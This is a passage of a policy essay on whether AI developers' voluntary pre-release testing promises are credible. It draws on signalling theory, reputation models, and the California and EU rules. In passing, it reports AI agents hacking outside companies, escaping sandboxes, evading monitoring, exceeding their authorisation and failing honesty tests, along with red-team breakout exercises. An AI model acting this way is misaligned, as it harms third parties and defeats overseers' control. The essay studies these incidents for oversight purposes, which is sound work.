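These studies mostly test whether joining changed a firm's behaviour, not whether outsiders could learn anything from its membership. Like education in Spence's model, a promise to test could identify careful developers without changing what they do. The evidence on whether Responsible Care membership identified improving firms is mixed. King and Lenox's data show almost no raw correlation between membership and yearly improvement. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's sample, however, air pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year among participants and 2.6% a year among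 non-participants between 1990 and 2000. Membership might therefore have helped outsiders guess which firms were improving, although the programme doesn't seem to have caused the improvement.

### Responsible Care after outside certification

Defenders of Responsible Care could reply that these studies describe a programme that no longer exists. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by October 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on the research, cites a federal report crediting King and Lenox's study with helping the programme achieve its promise.

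Studies of the certification period don't support this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. Certification could still have an effect at some plants, or an average effect too small to detect in these samples.

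The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) now reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 facilities with third-party audits. But it doesn't compare the council's members with other firms, so the reduction might have happened without Responsible Care.

Responsible Care therefore gives little support to the idea that adding an auditor will make a weak promise more reliable. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company has a proper management system even if the company pollutes no less than before. An AI company could similarly have well-run controls and still test its models badly. But the chemical industry is only one case, and AI companies are promising to run tests, which an auditor could check more directly than a general promise to improve.

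### Promises in place of regulation

A promise could be worse than no promise if it persuades a government not to legislate. Just Security, a law and policy publication, made a related objection to the voluntary review scheme that the president ordered in June 2026. It argued that a voluntary scheme cannot bind developers that are unwilling to take part, and that these are the developers it is most important for a safety law to cover.

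There is good reason to suspect this motive in the chemical industry. According to King and Lenox, the trade association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used the association's previously confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. In a chapter published by the US National Academies, Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. This evidence concerns the industry's motives and doesn't establish that the government would have passed stricter laws if the industry had done nothing.

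For AI, the evidence is mostly about timing. The Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models before it settled on the voluntary scheme, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In September, as calls for regulation mounted, the administration endorsed what the president called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord cannot explain why the administration had dropped licensing months earlier. CSIS thinks the administration had little appetite for regulating the industry anyway, so it might have held back even without promises from the companies.

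Promises can also prepare the way for laws. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it acknowledged that new laws and oversight would be necessary, but a year later the United States still had no binding rules to make companies follow through. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice. The signatories of the Accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* found the commitment's combination of internal controls and outside audits similar to some proposals in Congress.

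Companies may even keep a promise because they want to avoid regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson in which some firms cut pollution while others free-ride, because the firms that act would lose more if the voluntary programme failed and stricter rules followed. King and Lenox suggest that a similar threat helped the American nuclear industry's safety body, which by one account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The body could turn to a government regulator with the power to punish, and the regulator once shut down a plant after seeing the body's assessment. If fear of regulation is what makes companies keep their promises, a government that accepts a promise and drops the threat of regulation also removes much of the reason to keep it.

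### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

Meta's refusal to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2025 weakens the sceptics' case, because a company has little reason to refuse a promise that places no burden on it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Week in AI Governance* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so objections to the rest of the code don't fully explain its decision.

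Mowshowitz notes that the code introduces an enforcement mechanism, which the White House Accord lacks. Meta refused to sign the code but signed the Accord a year later. A sceptic could fairly conclude that companies think harder about a promise when breaking it has consequences. The refusal shows that developers don't sign everything governments ask them to, but it doesn't show that Meta was less willing to test, because a company that intended to test might still object to the legal risk.

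The sceptics would also be wrong if making a promise predicted what a company did afterwards. Large, well-known companies may be more likely both to sign and to test, so the promise would have to improve on a prediction based on size and past behaviour. King and Lenox could make this kind of comparison because most chemical firms stayed out of Responsible Care and the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in more concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join at the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. AI promises that almost every leading developer has signed present the same difficulty. Researchers could instead compare companies that made stronger promises with those that made weaker ones, or tests that a promise names with tests it leaves out.

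## The costly-signal view: delays, withheld products and other costs

A company that postpones a release gives up sales, so outsiders may learn more from a delay than from a press release. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner developed this idea in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report is mainly about how governments can judge intentions in AI, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

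CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it breaks its promise. This describes the harm from breaking a promise better than the losses from a delay, because a company that postpones a release loses money even if it keeps its word. CSET then describes a broader range of costs than its definition covers.

### Four kinds of cost

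Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, studied how states convince one another that they are serious. He distinguished leaders who tie their hands, by making it costly to back down later, from leaders who sink costs, by paying at the outset for something like mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

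| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Testing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | It publicly promises tests by a certain date and will lose customers if it skips them |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | It pays a non-refundable fee to register a model for testing |
| Installment costs | Later | None | It agrees to pay for outside monitoring every month |
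| Reducible costs | Now | It gets some of the money's worth back | It hires evaluators and sets aside computers before it has a model to test |

Real signals often mix these kinds of cost. In Quek's example, a state that builds a nuclear base abroad pays a sunk cost for construction and then installment costs for maintenance. CSET counts investment in testbeds as a sunk cost, but a testbed also makes later tests cheaper, so the investment is at least partly a reducible cost for a company that intends to run those tests.

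Installment costs have a particular weakness because the sender may stop incurring them partway through. A company that announces a 30-day delay can still release its model after ten days. Quek suggests that a sender may therefore also need to tie its hands, for example by publicly promising to incur the full cost.

Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country that threatened war over some territory. They learned that the threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at a cost of 0 to 4.04 at 2 and 4.95 at 10. With the other three kinds, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more convincing than one with no cost. Compared with no cost, a cost of 10 raised the ratings for sunk costs and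 tied hands, but its effect for installment costs was not statistically significant.

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a similar experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how these leaders judged a country's resolve. These experiments measure what people find convincing, which may not be what identifies a sincere sender. Threats of war are also very different from promises to test software, so the findings may not apply to those promises.

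### Spending that only a tester gets back

Reducible costs can separate committed developers from opportunistic ones at a lower cost to the committed developers than a fee can. In the model above, with a detection probability of 0.1, a fee of 80 would deter opportunists from making false promises, but it would leave a committed developer with a payoff of only 10.

Suppose that each developer instead has to spend the 80 on evaluation staff and equipment before it makes its promise. A developer that tests would have needed most of this anyway, so it saves 60 when it runs the tests. The committed developer now ends up with 70. An opportunist that skips the tests saves nothing. Even if everybody believed its bluff, it would earn 75 after spending 80, a loss of 5. If it ran the tests, it would lose 40. Since it would lose money either way, it stays silent.

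This works only if the staff and equipment are not much use for anything else. An opportunist that could recover the same 60 by moving its computers to training or customer service would earn 55 from a bluff. Specialist evaluators are probably harder to reassign than computers. Computing capacity is therefore a weak signal unless outsiders can see that the company has reserved it for tests.

### When a delay is evidence

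A delay may cost a committed developer and an opportunist the same amount in lost sales, but only the committed developer values what the tests find. In the model, the committed developer therefore accepts the delay for a gain of 100, while the opportunist, whose net cost is 120, does not. If the delay also brought 30 in free publicity, the opportunist's net cost would fall to 90 and it would accept too.

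A delay is therefore good evidence only if it costs more than a company could expect to gain from looking careful. To judge a real case, an outsider would want to know whether the cost was visible and large, whether it would have been larger for a company that only wanted to look careful, and whether something else explains the delay.

Even a very costly signal may not be credible if the company has much more to gain later by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that an aggressive state might send a costly signal, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. A developer could similarly delay a minor model to win trust and then skip the tests on a major one.

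### Claude before ChatGPT

CSET's example of a company accepting such a cost is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in early 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. It released Claude only after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. CSET argued that giving up potential revenue, which it classed as an installment cost, had made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that he had feared starting an arms race and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*).

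Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude looks costly in hindsight, but outsiders learned of it only from what the company said afterwards. It is also unclear how much Anthropic expected to lose, because no company had yet shown how popular a chatbot could be. OpenAI was in no great hurry either. Daily Sabah reports that it considered March 2023 as a launch date for a chat assistant, a year after Anthropic had trained Claude. An opportunist in Anthropic's position might therefore have expected to lose little by delaying.

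Amodei also said that Anthropic felt able to release Claude once someone else had started the race. That is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid starting one. But a promise to test is hardest to keep when a rival is ahead, and the Claude case doesn't show what Anthropic would do then.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

It was immediately public that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. UK AISI's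 tests gave outsiders some independent reason to take the danger seriously.

Outsiders could not see how much money Anthropic was giving up, and it may have been very little. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reported that leaked Anthropic documents described the model as "very expensive to serve". If Anthropic didn't have enough computers to offer the model widely, it lost few sales by restricting access.

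The restriction may have been profitable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. TPI Media Group pointed out that awe of the technology was good for Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive if it went public. Anthropic may also have worried about lawsuits from the victims of any hacking, a worry an opportunistic company would share.

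Anthropic's choice of partners helps a little in deciding between these explanations. A company that was only short of computers could have raised prices or started a waiting list, and would have had no particular reason to favour people who defend networks. The choice fits a concern about misuse better than it fits a shortage, but it fits a fear of lawsuits just as well.

A company may not always make such decisions freely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Unless somebody reports such a request, outsiders could easily mistake a limited release for the company's own caution.

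### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security failures. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

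These pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI is a committed developer. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and outsiders depended on OpenAI to tell them when training had stopped. OpenAI also used the time for useful work, having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. An opportunist would have had good reason to do the same, since another break-in could drive away customers or attract regulators.

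A pause that lasted until outsiders had confirmed the repairs would have been harder for an opportunist to copy. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

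The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because test results appear to have stopped a release. OpenAI called off the planned October launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

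OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so the delay was between two and seven weeks. The delay probably mattered to OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. But GPT-6.1 was an update, so OpenAI lost the extra sales from an improved model rather than a whole product line.

An opportunist that had skipped the tests would not have known about the problem. One that knew might still have held the model back, because the fault made the product worse. OpenAI said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Few businesses would want to buy a model with those faults. A clearer test of commitment would be whether a company withheld a model that customers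 loved but that was dangerous to other people.

Political pressure could also explain the decision, which OpenAI confirmed the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. But Beaumont notes that *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, which makes a planned publicity exercise somewhat less likely.

### Anthropic's delay after its share offering

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to improve safety and security. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and said the six-week delay was not a response to a security or safety risk. The delay therefore looks more voluntary than OpenAI's pauses, although Anthropic had disclosed break-ins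 by its models in July and public pressure on the whole industry had grown since.

The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The first investors had therefore already paid for their shares when they heard about the delay. An opportunistic company would also have preferred this timing, though it would still have had to explain any lost revenue to its new shareholders.

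Keeping a model off the market also costs less if the developer can still use it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models might never reach the public, and that the companies were discussing whether to keep future ones in-house. A company might gain more by using such a model for its own research than by selling it to competitors. Anthropic did limit such use by introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

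### Estimating the cost of a 30-day delay

The voluntary scheme that the president ordered in June 2026 sets aside 30 days for safety testing before general release. Chatham House notes that the government reportedly shortened the period from 90 days after lobbying, so somebody evidently thought the other 60 days were expensive. The cost of a 30-day delay to the developer could be estimated as:

cost = m × (g × R/12 + s × R) − c − p × L

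R is the developer's annual revenue, and g is the proportion by which the new model would increase it. The delay drives some customers to rivals for a year, taking a share s of the developer's annual revenue with them. The profit margin on lost revenue is m. The developer saves c by using its computers for something else while it waits. Testing reduces the chance of a serious incident by p, and such an incident would cost the developer L.

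The figures below are assumptions and do not describe a real company. Annual revenue is $36 billion, the margin is 50%, and the computers are worth $50 million in other uses. Testing reduces the chance of a $2 billion loss by two percentage points, an expected saving of $40 million.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed increase in revenue from the new model | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Assumed share of revenue lost to rivals for a year | 0% | 1% | 5% |
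| Profit lost because sales start late | $30 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| Profit lost to rivals | $0 | $180 million | $900 million |
| Savings from computers and fewer incidents | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Net cost of the delay | −$60 million | $240 million | $1,110 million |

The same 30 days could therefore cost the developer over a billion dollars or save it $60 million. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because they don't know how much the new model would earn or how many customers would leave. They may not even know the company's revenue. Axios reported that an OpenAI executive had accused Anthropic in a leaked memo of overstating its annualised revenue by billions. Outsiders also don't know when the model would otherwise have been ready. If engineers needed another month to fix unrelated faults, the testing delay cost nothing.

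Share prices are not much help either, because any effect of the delay would be hard to separate from the large movements in Anthropic's market value. It reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at about $1.3 trillion by the November announcement, during a wider fall in AI shares.

The estimate also covers only the developer's own losses. Suppose the incident would do $20 billion of harm to other people, and a committed developer cared about that harm as much as its own losses. Reducing the chance of this harm by two percentage points would be worth another $400 million to it. In the middle case, it would be $160 million better off for waiting, by its own reckoning, while an opportunist would be $240 million worse off. Outsiders want to know about this difference in values, but company accounts would not show it.

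### Ordinary conduct as evidence

Delays may also become less informative as more people pay attention to them. Rosenstock warns that once people reward a signal, others start producing it to get the reward. If investors and officials began to praise delays, a company could announce an October release it never expected to meet, then postpone it until November, citing safety.

Rosenstock would prefer other evidence to promises, including companies' everyday conduct, such as how they handle bad news. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July 2026 and announced that its models had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. These responses may be a better guide than a pledge to whether a company would admit to a worrying test result. The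 evidence is still thin, because Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, when Anthropic may have expected questions too.

Past conduct can also be a poor guide because a developer's commitment may not last. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect a state to become more aggressive as it gains power, and outsiders could reasonably worry about a company in the same way. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, it had no public shareholders and no consumer business to protect. Promises have an advantage over ordinary conduct because they can specify a future test, so outsiders know in advance what to look for instead of relying on whatever becomes visible.

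### What a company gives away by proving its case

The evidence that would make a costly signal convincing may be harmful to publish. CSET acknowledges that transparency can conflict with security and privacy. For example, when OpenAI tested its defences during the September pause, it found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Publishing the flaw immediately would have been good evidence that the tests were serious, but it would have helped attackers before users could install a fix.

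Privacy creates a similar problem. Anthropic declined to name the three organisations its models had hacked. This may have protected the organisations, but it also meant nobody could ask them to confirm Anthropic's account. Publishing more doesn't necessarily help, because companies can mislead people with entirely true information, as Rosenstock notes.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises policymakers to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal AI capabilities. A developer could show sensitive evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. The public would then need a reason to trust those outsiders.

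## The view that promises bind over time through reputation, peers and law

A developer's promise may become harder to break over time, even if it persuades nobody at first. By the time the developer is tempted to skip a test, customers may have chosen its products because of the promise, rivals may have made the same one, and a legislature may have made it a legal duty. People who hold this view can accept most of what the sceptics say about how companies come to sign pledges, but they disagree with them about what happens afterwards.

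### Reputation over many releases

Suppose that a developer promises to test every release, rather than the single release in the signalling model above. Suppose also that outsiders fully believe the developer until they catch it skipping a test, and never again after that. An opportunist whose testing cost is 80 earns 20 on each release it tests. If the detection probability is 0.1, it earns an average of 75 per release by skipping the tests, but only until outsiders catch it.

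Let d be the chance that each release is followed by another on which trust is worth just as much. Testing every time is then worth 20/(1 − d) in total, and skipping every time is worth 75/(1 − 0.9d). Testing is the better plan if d is above about 0.965, which corresponds to roughly 28 expected releases. If the detection probability is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.88, or eight or nine expected releases. Reputation can therefore make up for some weakness in detection, because every skipped test gives outsiders another chance to detect it. Even with a detection probability of 0.1 per release, they are more likely than not to catch a developer that always skips testing within seven releases.

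Reputation has no such effect on an opportunist with a testing cost of 120, because it would lose 20 on every release it tested, however many releases lay ahead. The effect also weakens if a developer expects trust to matter less in future. A company that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals has little reason to protect its reputation for later models.

The calculation also assumes that people permanently abandon a developer they catch breaking a promise, and there is little sign of this so far. OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation above $1 trillion months after the Hugging Face break-in. Customers had limited reason to leave, since the break-in harmed another company rather than them.

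Employees may matter more than customers or investors because they can see whether a test took place, and a broken promise is more likely to be detected if they are willing to speak out. When the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026, its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quoted current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

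California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some whistleblowers, but legislators removed contractors from those protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The change may exclude some of the outside experts whom developers hire to attack their models before release.

### Rivals that made the same promise

A developer's competitors know the technology and have a commercial interest in exposing a broken promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) used a mathematical model to study whether promises between competitors could make a race to develop AI safer.

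In the model, two companies race to dominate a market. At each step, a company can follow safety precautions or ignore them. Following them costs 1 per step and holds the company to a speed of 1. A company that ignores them avoids that cost and moves at a speed s, which is 1.5 in the main example. The companies share a market worth 4 per step in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish the race, which takes about 100 steps at a speed of 1, wins a prize of 10,000, and the two split it if they tie. A company that ignores precautions risks a disaster that would wipe out all its gains.

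If that risk is 60%, the formulas give these average payoffs per step:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each company earns more by ignoring precautions, whatever its rival does. So both ignore them and earn 31 each, although they would have earned 51 each if both had been careful.

This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Leaving aside the small gains made along the way, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, which is one third in the example. If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), about 78%, safe companies earn more on average in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe ones. Safe conduct then spreads without any agreement, because the model's 100 companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

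Han and colleagues then let the companies promise each other to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both promise, and each company that promises pays a small commitment cost at every step for the options it gives up. This leads to five strategies:

| Strategy | Does it promise? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Is safe if its rival also promises, and punishes a rival that cheats |
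| Passive co-operator | Yes | Is safe if its rival also promises, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Ignores precautions anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Ignores precautions |
| Quiet safe company | No | Always takes precautions |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the enforcer. In one case, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer is then faster. In another case, each loses 1 from its starting speed, so the enforcer stops while the cheat still moves at 0.5.

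Open risk-takers dominate when the risk of disaster is low. Quiet safe companies dominate when it is high, because they get the benefits of safety without paying the commitment cost. Enforcers dominate in the lower part of the range between one third and 78%, where promises are most useful. They do well partly because they take precautions only with a rival that has promised to do the same, so an open risk-taker cannot exploit them. But some cheats survive if punishment hurts the enforcer as much as the cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

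The model gives a reason to think that promises between rivals can work, but it assumes that each company knows whether its rival took precautions at the previous step and that the enforcer always punishes a breach. Unlike the signalling model, it doesn't include a probability of detection. An AI developer that reads a rival's system card usually can't tell whether the rival tested thoroughly, and it has no obvious way to slow that rival down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the public reputation of a company that cheats, but someone would still have to show that it cheated.

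Another concern in the paper is that punishing all risk-taking would suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. But the paper measures the collective good only by the companies' payoffs. In its model, a disaster wipes out the careless company's winnings and harms no one else. If disasters also harmed the public, precautions would be worth taking at lower levels of risk than the model suggests.

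Peers can even make a failure easier to excuse, since a company that breaks a promise alone cannot say that others face the same problem. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the California suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

### Promises as prototypes for regulation

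In the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on if-then commitments, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the ideas behind them, argued that voluntary promises could prepare the way for law. A developer making such a commitment promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get such help from it.

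People who disagree about the danger can agree to a promise of this kind, because those who think the capability is imminent expect the promise to produce real protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the promise to require little beyond the tests. Companies can also learn which tests and protections are practical by trying them, so that a regulator would not have to invent them. The promise also lets companies plan ahead. Anthropic, for example, said that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time for the capabilities its policy described.

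Later events in California fit this argument fairly well. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and carry out safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it. By 2025, most large developers had published safety frameworks, as they had promised at Seoul, and that year the governor signed SB 53, which is built around such frameworks. A company would struggle to call a requirement unworkable when it was already meeting it voluntarily. The promises may not explain why the governor signed the second bill, though, because SB 53 was also milder.

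Legislators made the California bill milder still as they amended it. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own protocols. Legislators dropped that requirement and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If promises serve as prototypes for laws, legislators may copy their weaknesses too. The most important weakness they copied is that each developer writes its own framework.

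### When a developer departs from its own framework

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside assessors took part.

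A company can therefore be fined for failing to comply with its framework, even though it chose those particular terms voluntarily. This partly answers the former CFIUS official's complaint about unenforceable verbs. A developer must also publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an old model. That could help with the problem in the Mythos Preview tests, where a later checkpoint performed much better than the first, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a change is large enough to require a new report.

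The law lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. As the law is worded, a developer could weaken a testing requirement, release a model under the new terms and explain the change a few weeks later. The justification might embarrass the company, but the law doesn't require it to be a good one.

The fine is also small compared with the possible gains. In the middle case of the estimate above, a 30-day delay cost the developer $240 million, so a maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not persuade it to wait, even if the state were certain to catch it. If SB 53 deters large developers, it must do so mostly through publicity or the evidence it creates for other lawsuits. For example, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted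 versions for five years.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, showed how such a law might work in practice. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

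OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had tried to clarify it in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

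The published framework gave critics a specific commitment to hold OpenAI to, which supports the view that promises become more binding over time. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests that decided whether it applied, and then interpreted it in its own favour. SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable, good-faith statements about risk and compliance, but not for failing to comply. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI's sincerity would therefore not settle the matter. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

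The ban on misleading statements might also discourage candour. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, worried that companies would say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. The required reports limit how much a large developer can leave unsaid, but employees' informal remarks often reveal more than the reports do.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's draft would have required audits from 2030, but that provision was removed. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its framework every year could find departures that would otherwise never become public.

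The European Union's rules depend less on what a company has promised. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks they find. Signing the code of practice gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies, and commits it to writing and following a safety framework. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It takes account of commitments made under the code when it sets the amount. For a developer with the $36 billion in revenue assumed in the delay estimate, the maximum fine would be $1.08 billion, more than four times the middle estimate of what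 a 30-day delay would cost.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The suit relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the California Attorney General's Office, these statements misled customers and the public, and OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The suit does not rely on a broken promise to test before release. OpenAI did run tests, and the state objects to how it ran them.

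The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The first covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so misleading assurances matter to that claim. The nuisance claim would not require a promise. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe development and testing outweighs its social value. A victory on nuisance alone would give other developers a reason to contain their models better, but wouldn't establish that companies must keep their safety promises.

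The size of the fines would depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. They would be much larger if it counted every customer who had received a misleading assurance. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates, either of which could matter more than the fines.

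The figure of 80 incidents suggests that law can also strengthen a promise by giving investigators the power to demand information. OpenAI disclosed the figure to an investigator who could issue subpoenas, whereas a customer or journalist could not have demanded it. But an investigation's success still depends on how far the company co-operates. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on any of this when IBTimes UK reported the case.

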